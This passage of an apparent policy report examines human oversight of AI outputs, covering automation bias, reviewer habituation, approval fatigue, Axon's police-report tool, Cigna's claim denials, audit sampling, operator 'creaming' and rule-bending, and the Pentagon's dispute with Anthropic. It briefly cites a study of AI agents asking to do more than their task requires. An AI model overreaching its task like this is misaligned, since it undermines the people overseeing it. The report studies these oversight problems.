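One hiring experiment gave people about as much time as the agency's reviewers would have. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job candidates. In each scenario, they had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview, which left at most 48 seconds per résumé. The researchers simulated the AI, so they could control which racial group it favoured.

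Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Even participants who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed the bias.

However, the researchers deliberately used work histories of similar quality, so participants lost little by following the AI. Each participant also saw only four scenarios, too few to notice a pattern that a recruiter might spot over several months. Because everyone had the same time limit, the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped.

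People can also be quick to accept wrong answers when they don't know the subject. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants agreed with 78% of a language model's incorrect answers when it gave no explanation or sources. They spent an average of 53 seconds on each. The experiment used questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the rate would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

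Some errors are hard to notice because nothing appears to have gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed the automated checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants easily recognised the visible failures but often missed the faults in code that had passed, even when they were highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. A recruiter could similarly miss a strong applicant whom the hiring tool has wrongly ranked 300th, because the screen looks the same as it would if the ranking were right.

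Before the main experiment, the researchers interviewed twelve people, one of whom said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." The experiment did not test the effect of time pressure.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an image-recognition system. In each round, the experts had a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of the AI-assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong prediction. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

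An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), measures how far the experts moved towards the AI's prediction, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave up a correct answer, they moved an average of 0.58 without time pressure and 0.65 with it. Time pressure had no statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in an experiment with 28 people.

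This is weaker evidence against short checks than it might seem from the arithmetic. But pathologists normally make these estimates fairly quickly, by eye. A recruiter who has 43 seconds for a file that takes five minutes to review has to leave most of it unread, which is probably a bigger handicap than having to look at an image faster.

The evidence is clearer that less qualified reviewers miss more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The agency would therefore probably miss more errors with 28 trainees than with 28 experienced recruiters,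 though the experienced recruiters would miss some too.

An operator might try to save time by giving reviewers a second AI tool to check the first. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested this idea by having people judge AI-generated answers, 70% of which were correct. Those who had a language model to help them were faster than those who had only the source document. They also trusted the answers more and accepted more of them, so part of the time saved may have come from less scrutiny.

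### How reviewers get used to approving

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They gave 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments per review fell by 22%, while the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

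Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, with code waiting longer in a queue and then getting a quicker look. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had probably not become more lenient in general. But the AI agents were updated during those months, and their code may have improved. Better code would also earn more approvals and need fewer comments. The researchers had no measure of how many faults got through, so they could not separate the two explanations.

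Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with AI agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in one session. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

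Approval prompts stop some harmful actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested how people respond when an agent asks to do more than its task requires. With ordinary approval prompts, participants refused 60% of these excessive actions and approved the other 40%. Such prompts are worth having, but an operator that described them as full human oversight would be exaggerating.

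According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue, in which people get used to approval prompts and stop reading them, is a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic's usage policy, however, does not limit how many recommendations one person may review in a day.

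Reviewers do not always accept AI drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used only 19.4% of the replies to patients that AI drafted for them. Other hospital pilots had similar results, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, and clinicians edited nearly all the drafts they used.

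The difference is probably due to how much work it takes to ignore the AI. A clinician who dislikes a draft can write a reply in the usual way, which may even be quicker. A recruiter who distrusts a ranking of 500 people has to read the applications, while approving the ranking takes one click. Operators can design the system so that approval takes more effort, for example by requiring the reviewer to record a reason for each rejection before it goes out.

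Careful review can be very effective. *For the record* reports that human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But review takes time, which weakens the reason for buying the tool. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinics found that AI drafts could add editing work (reported in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, 2026).

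### Police reports with no first draft

Draft One, a product from the police technology company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, investigated it in 2025 using public records from police agencies. EFF describes the underlying model as "a ChatGPT variant", so Axon is an operator in the sense used here. EFF examined the product's own safeguards and did not assess compliance with OpenAI's usage policy.

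Axon's software leaves bracketed gaps in the draft report to encourage officers to add details, though officers can delete them. Before using the text, the officer must sign a statement that they have reviewed it and made any necessary edits. Axon also built in safeguards to deter officers from submitting a report unread, but it told one police department that a bug had let officers get around these at least three times.

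Draft One does not save the original draft, so once the officer copies the text into the police records system and closes the window, nobody can compare the draft with the final report. An Axon product manager said this was "by design" because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers. The activity log records that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not whether the officer edited the draft.

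Departments set up the remaining safeguards differently. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office required each report written with AI's help to include a line saying so. By searching for that line, it found more than 3,000 such reports from December 2024 to March 2025. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list theirs. A supervisor there would have had trouble finding a sample of AI-written reports to check.

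Axon told Ars Technica, for its article *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that an officer must edit, review and approve every report, and that police have traditionally kept only the final version. But an officer who signs an AI draft may not have read it, let alone composed each sentence as they would when writing unaided.

EFF, which opposes the use of AI to write police reports, found that departments would have great difficulty telling whether officers read the drafts before approving them. Its investigation does not show that officers approve drafts unread. Axon sells the product as a way to reduce paperwork, but an officer who checks every sentence against their memory of the incident saves less time. Without the drafts, a department can measure the time saved but not the quality of the review.

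### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor at a health insurer to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. This case did not involve a language model.

Cigna used a system called PXDX to check whether the treatment on a claim was on the company's list for that diagnosis. The system approved matching claims automatically and sent the others to doctors, who could deny them in batches without opening the patients' files. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to HealthLeaders.

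Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. If each review had taken five minutes, the total would have been 25,000 hours, and roughly 100 doctors would have had to review for six hours every working day over the two months.

Cigna defended the system by saying that automation let it pay providers quickly and gave doctors more time for complex cases, according to an interview with a ProPublica reporter carried by OPB. Cigna also said that a denial should not cost patients anything extra if they used providers in its network. When patients later sued, the company called the lawsuit "highly questionable" and said it used the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures, The Hospitalist reported.

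This defence is partly reasonable, because an insurer that pays straightforward claims automatically can save its doctors' time for harder ones. Anthropic's policy also waives prior review for decisions to pay a claim. But the 300,000 cases were denials, where patients have the most to gain from a doctor opening the file. To justify such brief reviews, Cigna would need to show that full reviews would rarely have reversed the denials. The number of successful appeals would be weak evidence of this, because many patients may never appeal.

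Overwork doesn't seem to be the main reason Cigna's doctors denied claims so quickly. The frontline staff Lipsky described invented shortcuts to cope with their caseloads, but Cigna gave its doctors one. If Cigna had doubled the number of doctors and kept the same system, each might have denied half as many claims at the same speed.

### When checking a sample is enough

Sampling can be a sensible way to supervise AI when mistakes are cheap and the operator measures how often they happen. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a formula for the error rate below which checking every output costs more time than it saves:

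q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time needed to find an error that is present, R is the time needed to repair one, and c is the harm done by an error that gets through, also measured in time. If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing it does harm equivalent to 600 minutes, the threshold is an error rate of about 0.85%, below which checking the model's work every time isn't worthwhile.

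The answer depends heavily on whose losses the operator counts. A wrongly rejected applicant might lose a year's salary, while the agency might lose an hour answering a complaint. If the agency counted only its own hour, the threshold would rise to 10%, and it would conclude that a tool that misjudged one applicant in eleven needed no review. This is a good reason for a developer to require review instead of leaving the decision to the operator.

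An operator also has to show that the error rate is below the threshold. In Lijo's example, it would need to check 352 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident of this. The agency's four reviewers could do that in a day and a quarter. They would need to spend the full five minutes on each output, because clean results from 43-second checks might only mean that the reviewers had missed the errors.

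Overestimating a model's reliability can lead a reviewer to miss errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked figures in short financial briefs. Compared with when it had the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief when it was told that errors were a tenth as common. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, who might respond less sharply to a stated error rate.

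Operators can test their reviewers by planting errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that are known to be wrong and are blocked from taking effect. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If reviewers catch 40% of the planted errors and find ten real errors in a sample, the sample probably contained about 25 real errors.

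*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot that is a good example of measured sampling. Thirty-one doctors used an AI tool to help write 7,545 clinic notes, and doctors formally evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for invented content, omissions, bias and material that did not belong, and rated how much harm each error could have done if left uncorrected. The sample measured the tool's quality but was not the patients' only protection, because the doctors could still edit their notes.

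If the hiring agency fully checked the recommendations for a random 288 of its 2,000 applicants and found 5% of them wrong, it could estimate the overall error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That would be enough to decide whether to keep using the tool, but most of the applicants with a wrong recommendation would not be in the sample.

Choosing cases by risk could help more of them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. An operator that compared only accuracy would have treated the two as interchangeable. At those rates, the agency would need either 784 or 592 reviews a day, and its four reviewers can do 288.

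## Do operators favour easy users and cheap duties?

An operator that can't supervise all its cases can reduce their number by turning away the people who need the most supervision. This would be a form of creaming, or favouring the easiest clients, as the employment counsellors Lipsky described did. The evidence of creaming in public services is mixed, and applying it to the users of AI products is an inference. There is more direct evidence of a related habit, in which an operator does the easy part of a duty and skips the part that takes more work.

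### Targets in a US job-training programme

Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, more than 600 local centres trained disadvantaged Americans for work. The government judged each centre mainly by how many trainees had jobs when they left or 13 weeks later, and by the wages of those who found work. A successful centre could increase its regular budget by as much as 20% to 30%, according to *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002).

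These targets rewarded a centre for what trainees earned after training, regardless of what they would have earned without it. Suppose training would raise one applicant's earnings from $18,000 to $19,000 and another's from $4,000 to $8,000. The second applicant gains four times as much, but the first does more for the centre's average. States could adjust the targets for the kind of people a centre served, which would have reduced the temptation to favour applicants like the first, but not necessarily removed it.

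Researchers disagree about how often job training centres favoured the most employable applicants, a practice known as creaming. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that performance targets did lead to creaming. But Heckman, Smith and Taber (1996), in *What Do Bureaucrats Do?*, studied records of everyone who applied to one centre over two years and found that its caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants. They suggest that the targets may have worked against the caseworkers' own preferences. Both findings could be right if the targets encouraged creaming but the caseworkers at this centre had a stronger preference for less employable applicants.

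Creaming may also have wasted less money than critics feared. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith used an experiment in which 16 centres randomly gave some accepted applicants access to training and denied it to the rest for 18 months. They compared people at the same earnings percentile in each group. For women, the gain from training was zero in the lowest fifth, fairly constant up to the 90th percentile, and higher above that. A centre that chose women with good prospects would therefore have lost little of the total benefit.

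This calculation assumes that training doesn't change anyone's rank. It also leaves out fairness. The Act promised training to those "most in need" of it, and a programme can use its budget efficiently without helping those people.

### Whom caseworkers want to help

Creaming can also come from the staff themselves. In *Creaming among Caseworkers*, Guul, Pedersen and Petersen (2021) gave 1,595 Danish caseworkers a description of a client, independently varying whether the client seemed competent and whether the client seemed motivated. Both qualities made caseworkers more willing to spend extra time and effort, with motivation mattering more than competence, and they were most willing to help a client who seemed to have both.

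Caseworkers may prefer motivated clients for reasons other than creaming. They might expect a motivated client to find a job sooner, or feel that effort deserves a reward. The preference for competent clients is better evidence of creaming, because competent people probably need less help and have done nothing in particular to earn more of it.

Other frontline workers favoured people in greater need. Jilke and Tummers (2018), in *Which Clients are Deserving of Help?*, showed 344 US teachers pairs of student profiles and asked which student they would give extra help. Teachers tended to choose students with low grades and, to a lesser extent, hard-working students. High grades, the cue closest to creaming, gave students no advantage.

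*Deservingness and street-level decision-making* (Lundin and Häggblom, 2022) found that Swedish employment officers would spend more working time on passive jobseekers, who needed more help, than on active ones. But the officers were no more likely to offer the passive jobseekers a place on an expensive training course. Need may therefore matter more when staff give their own time than when they allocate scarce places.

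All three experiments used invented clients, so they measured what staff said they would do. Real workplaces may reward different choices. Jilke and Tummers cite an earlier study in which supervisors gave higher ratings to frontline workers who prioritised motivated clients.

An operator's staff probably wouldn't feel the same sympathy for needy users. A teacher knows the pupil who is struggling, but the product manager who sets an age limit or blocks a topic may never meet anyone it affects. Operators' decisions probably depend more on budgets, as the training centres' did, than on feelings, as the caseworkers' did.

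### Turning away difficult users

Creaming might work as follows in some hypothetical products. A companion app, where users talk to a chatbot as they would to a friend, could bar everyone under 18 instead of meeting the developer's extra rules for minors. A health chatbot could refuse to help anyone who is pregnant or takes several medicines. A hiring company could avoid places where the law requires an audit, much as one employer stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere.

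An operator that tracks success rates has the same temptation as a training centre to avoid hard cases. Suppose a retailer's customer-service chatbot receives 800 simple questions and 200 complicated ones a day. It resolves 95% of the simple ones and 40% of the complicated ones, so its overall success rate is 84%. If the operator blocks the complicated questions, the rate rises to 95%, even though the chatbot resolves 80 fewer questions a day.

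Whether this harms customers depends on what happens to the blocked questions, and the success rate is 95% in either case. Customers are better off if trained staff take all 200 and resolve 150. But if the chatbot just sends people to a help page they have already read, the operator has improved its figures by leaving them without help.

Exclusion can be the right response to risk. A small company with no clinician probably shouldn't let its wellness app counsel someone in a mental health crisis. It is safer for the app to direct that person to a crisis service than to improvise. Private operators also have more freedom than caseworkers to choose whom they serve. Guul and colleagues argue that, except in rare cases such as medical triage, creaming violates the principle that public servants treat citizens equally. A usage policy restricts what operators may do but generally doesn't oblige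 them to serve anyone, although discrimination law may limit whom they can refuse.

Excluding people from a product protects them only if it keeps them out. An operator can easily add "adults only" to its terms of service, but a 14-year-old can tick the box anyway. If the operator then designs the product as though every user were an adult, the child uses it without safeguards meant for children. This is arguably worse than admitting children and building some protection for them. A developer judging an exclusion would need to know how many excluded people still get in and what happens to those who don't.

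Data on who uses a product would not be enough to show whether its operator favours easy users. Heckman and Smith, in *The Determinants of Participation in a Social Program*, found that people's own choices, and whether they knew they were eligible, explained much of who took part in the US training programme. Similarly, an app may have few elderly users because the operator turned them away, or because they had never heard of it or didn't want it. The study of the single training centre could examine the caseworkers' choices because it included the applicants they rejected. For an AI product, the equivalent would be a record of refused sign-ups and blocked conversations, which normally only the operator could provide.

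### Doing the cheap part of a duty

Operators can also serve every user but skimp on their duties. The best evidence comes from custom GPTs, a kind of ChatGPT app. Builders can connect these apps to outside online services through add-ons that OpenAI calls Actions. An Action may send what users type to servers that OpenAI doesn't control, so OpenAI requires every Action to have a privacy policy.

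Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 4,592 Actions in May 2024. They could download a document from the privacy policy link for 94% of them, but only 5.8% of the Actions had a policy that accounted for all the data they collected. Supplying a working link takes less work than writing a complete policy, and far more builders had done it.

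Builders describe in ordinary language the data that an Action needs, so that the model sends the right data. Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort these descriptions into 145 types of data, such as email addresses and search queries. They then used a model to check whether the privacy policy mentioned each type. According to the study's abstract, 5.8% of Actions "clearly" disclosed their data collection, but the detailed results also count policies that covered the data only in broad terms.

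The 5.8% figure makes builders look somewhat worse than they were. An Action failed if its policy left out a single type of data, and nearly half the Actions disclosed more than half of what they collected. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about 13% of the gaps and contradictions the software had flagged were not real. One false flag could fail an Action whose policy was complete, so the true share is probably higher than 5.8%.

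Still, many of the documents could not have informed anyone. Wu and colleagues examined the privacy policies that appeared at least four times in their collection. About a third belonged to outside services such as GitHub or Google, and 27% were blank. A few were OpenAI's own policy, and a few contained only a tracking pixel, an invisible image that websites use to monitor visitors. Some of the repetition was reasonable, since a company with several Actions can use one policy for all of them.

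The omissions can involve sensitive information. One custom GPT asked users to upload chest X-rays so it could check for pneumonia, and it sent the images to an outside server. The researchers could not open its privacy policy.

A later study, *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), tested only the links to privacy policies. Of the 500 most popular custom GPTs, 91 used outside services, on 109 domains. The privacy policy link opened for 92 of the domains. Nine links were broken, including a placeholder address that the builder had never replaced. Five led to a company's homepage, two timed out and two returned server errors. These counts add up to 110, so the researchers apparently counted one link twice.

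About 84% of the links worked, compared with 94% in the earlier study. This doesn't show that builders became more careless, because the samples were different and a server error may last only an hour. Yan and colleagues also did not check whether the policies were accurate, so a link to a misleading policy counted as a success.

Calling this pattern creaming stretches the term, because Lipsky's counsellors chose among people, whereas these builders offered everyone the same product and chose which parts of a duty to fulfil. The reasoning may be similar, since in both cases someone with limited time does whatever produces a visible success with the least effort. But the effect on people differs, because a jobseeker whom a counsellor ignores at least knows they are still waiting for help, while someone who uses a custom GPT with a borrowed privacy policy will probably never notice that anything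 is missing.

Symbolic compliance explains the pattern equally well. A link to GitHub's privacy policy looks like disclosure but reveals nothing about what the Action collects. According to Yan and colleagues, OpenAI requires a privacy policy link but does not enforce any review of the policy's content. A builder who supplies only the link might be short of time or might care only about passing the check, and the published files look the same in both cases.

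Inexperience is another plausible explanation. About 2% of the custom GPTs with Actions included "OpenAI Profile", an example Action from OpenAI's building tool that these apps didn't need. Wu and colleagues suspect that many builders left it in by accident and that many were not experienced developers. Such a builder might not know what data an Action collects, let alone that the privacy policy should describe it.

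Actions that collected more types of data disclosed only a slightly smaller share of them. This counts slightly against the idea that builders were saving effort, since the share should have fallen much more if describing each type were the main obstacle. But this is a weak test, because a builder who copies a template does the same amount of work however much data the Action collects.

OpenAI already lets people build custom GPTs by chatting with a language model, and Wu and colleagues propose that the same model draft a privacy policy from the Action's own data descriptions. An accurate policy would then take almost no effort or expertise, so if builders still published blank or borrowed policies, lack of time and inexperience would be much less convincing explanations.

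Anthropic's two duties for high-risk uses also require very different amounts of work, since adding a sentence about AI to a job advertisement is far easier than properly reviewing the applications. If employers favour the easier duty, many will publish the sentence without doing the review, so a developer that finds the sentence learns little about whether anyone read the applications.

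## When do operators bend a rule or press to have it changed?

Someone who bends a rule departs from it deliberately and believes, or at least says, that this serves the rule's purpose or a client's interest. A builder who links to a blank privacy policy may not be bending a rule in this sense, because they may not know that anything is wrong with the policy. Researchers in public administration call well-meant rule-bending "prosocial rule-breaking". They have studied it mostly among public employees, so applying their findings to AI operators is an inference.

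### Which workers bend rules, and for whom

DeHart-Davis (2007), in *The Unbureaucratic Personality*, interviewed 90 employees of four cities in the American Midwest and received survey replies from 645. One foreman was supposed to repair only city-owned streets, but he mended potholes in others too: "I'll just sneak out and fill the hole." A parks supervisor kept his own unofficial record of time off because he thought the official procedure was useless.

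The survey used nine statements to score each person's willingness to bend rules from 0 to 27, and the average was about 12. People scored higher if they described themselves as nonconformist, liked taking risks, or saw a lot of red tape in their city. Those who had to ask a supervisor before doing almost anything also scored higher, although DeHart-Davis had expected close control to discourage bending.

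She had also expected people with a strong commitment to public service to bend rules more, but they scored slightly lower on the rule-bending scale, though this result is statistically weak. The scale also combined selfish and generous reasons for bending rules, such as making one's own job easier and doing a better job for the city, so a high score could reflect either motive.

Borry and Henderson (2020) avoided this problem in *Patients, Protocols, and Prosocial Behavior* by surveying paramedics specifically about breaking rules to help patients. The paramedics' willingness to do so was related to aspects of their organisation's ethical climate and to their own expertise, experience, conformity and appetite for risk, but not to their empathy. Neither survey supports the idea that the most caring workers bend the most rules.

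A client's situation can still make a difference. In *Breaking the rules, but for whom?*, Schmidt, Bernards and van der Pas (2025) gave each of 58 professionals in Dutch social welfare teams several invented cases. The client's need for help influenced the professionals most strongly. The experiment compared how the same worker treated different clients, which may explain why it found an effect of need while the paramedic survey found no effect of empathy. A worker who is no kinder than their colleagues may still bend a rule for someone in serious trouble.

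But workers do not always bend rules for the neediest people. Hansen asked 407 Danish unemployment caseworkers whether they would penalise clients who had broken the rules. The caseworkers were more lenient with clients who seemed motivated, had no earlier penalties and had more work experience. The results of the two experiments may differ because they involved different favours. Professionals might think first about need when they give extra help, but about whether the client will behave next time when they overlook misconduct.

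Some rules are also easier to break than others. In *Formalization and Consistency Heighten Organizational Rule Following*, Borry, DeHart-Davis and colleagues (2018) asked 150 public works managers whether they would follow a rule requiring them to suspend an employee without pay for repeatedly arriving late without an excuse. The researchers varied whether the rule was in writing and whether the organisation applied it consistently.

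| | Applied inconsistently | Applied consistently |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten rule | 34% would follow it | 66% |
| Written rule | 81% | 97% |

Usage policies are written, so the bottom row applies to operators. In that row, inconsistency raised the share of managers who said they would break the rule from 3% to 19%. Each group had fewer than 40 managers on average, so the difference is only about six people. The managers were also predicting their own behaviour, and some may have thought the rule was too harsh to deserve obedience.

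### Three reasons to bend a usage policy

An operator might bend a rule when following it would serve a particular user badly. Suppose a health app uses Claude to explain patients' test results, and Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review each explanation. A patient's results arrive on Friday evening, when the app's only clinician is off until Monday. The operator releases the explanation without review to spare the patient a weekend of worry. The patient is better off if the explanation is right, but without the review nobody will catch a mistake.

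There is evidence that employees break rules for this sort of reason. BenefitsPRO's *Employee rule breaking not always a negative study finds* (2023) describes University of British Columbia research on employees who bent or broke company rules to look after customers. They generally did not feel guilty, because they were trying to help, and they felt more competent and independent. Someone who feels this way has little reason to report what they did. If the app's staff thought they were being kind, the developer might never learn that its rule worked badly at weekends.

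Good intentions can also lead people to do serious harm. DeHart-Davis recounts older research by Cohen on counsellors at an American unemployment agency. State law required the counsellors to report employers who discriminated by race, but they didn't, and they even taught employers how to discriminate without getting caught. They believed they were helping by sparing non-white applicants the hurt feelings and cab fare of a pointless interview, and by keeping important local employers out of trouble.

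The counsellors also wanted to keep those employers as clients, which is a second reason for bending rules. An AI operator has a stronger motive to keep its customers because they pay it. The company behind the hiring tool might block every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. If its largest customer threatened to cancel unless the block was gone by Monday, the company could remove it and tell itself that the employer was responsible for the review anyway.

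The Swiss vets who neglected farm inspections were also worried about annoying the farmers who paid them. Axon, which sells the police-report software, cited its customers' convenience as a reason for not keeping first drafts, but this does not show that it broke any usage policy.

In these cases, "serving the client" is ambiguous. The hiring company could sincerely say it was helping its client, the employer, while it removed a protection for applicants. Staff might not see this as departing from the rules. Breslin and Wood (2016), who studied social care in the UK, attribute rule-breaking to tension between formal and informal rules at several levels of an organisation. At a software company, the formal rule might be the usage policy, and the informal rule might be that nobody should lose the biggest account.

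The third reason is that competitors seem to be breaking the rule already. The closest evidence comes from a medical facility in Tokyo, where Mitsuhashi, Mitsuhashi and Urao examined records of nurses giving patients medication. Nurses were more likely to break the rules for checking a patient's identity after more exposure to colleagues who broke rules. This is better evidence of behaviour than the surveys because it records what nurses did on particular tasks.

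Unlike nurses, who can watch one another work, an operator usually sees only a competitor's finished product. A rival whose software reads applicants' emotions may be using another developer's model or have an approved exception, so an operator that copied the feature on Claude could break a rule that its competitor has not broken.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

An ordinary operator that dislikes a rule can follow it, break it or switch to another developer. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, instead tried to make a developer remove a rule from its usage policy.

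The Department of War began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

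Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what happened next, drawing on an appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

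The government then did much more than end a contract. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

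The department's main argument was that it could not rely on a tool whose maker might restrict it. Under Secretary Emil Michael pointed out in a memorandum that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about the role of Anthropic's technology in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

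The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch" in Claude. It had stated its restrictions openly and wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. According to Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, it also argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration and could do the same to any contractor whose views officials disliked.

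The department's practical worry is reasonable. A commander needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will work, and a promise from the supplier may not be enough. That is a good reason to buy a different model, but it does not explain why a contractor that makes aircraft parts for the military should stop using Claude to answer civilian customers' questions.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the measures "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also found that the government had acted without first giving Anthropic the due process the Constitution required. But she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another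 supplier, a distinction that Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, considers central to the ruling.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears challenges under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

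*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude to stop it from performing national security work. The majority read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to function. Even without a kill switch, Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department could not keep using an old version forever.

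The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation. The two courts reviewed different designations, so their conclusions conflict less than they seem to. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the narrower law in her case.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law alongside words such as "sabotage", so it should cover only deceptive and subversive acts, not the open enforcement of restrictions the customer had known about. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Other developers negotiate with the department knowing what happened to Anthropic, so their agreement to broader terms would be weak evidence that they think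 those terms are right.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in place, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

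Both sides understood the two restrictions, but the customer rejected any restriction beyond the law, so a more precise definition of "mass surveillance" would probably not have satisfied it. In Matland's model, power decides the outcome of cases like this, where the rule is clear and conflict is high.

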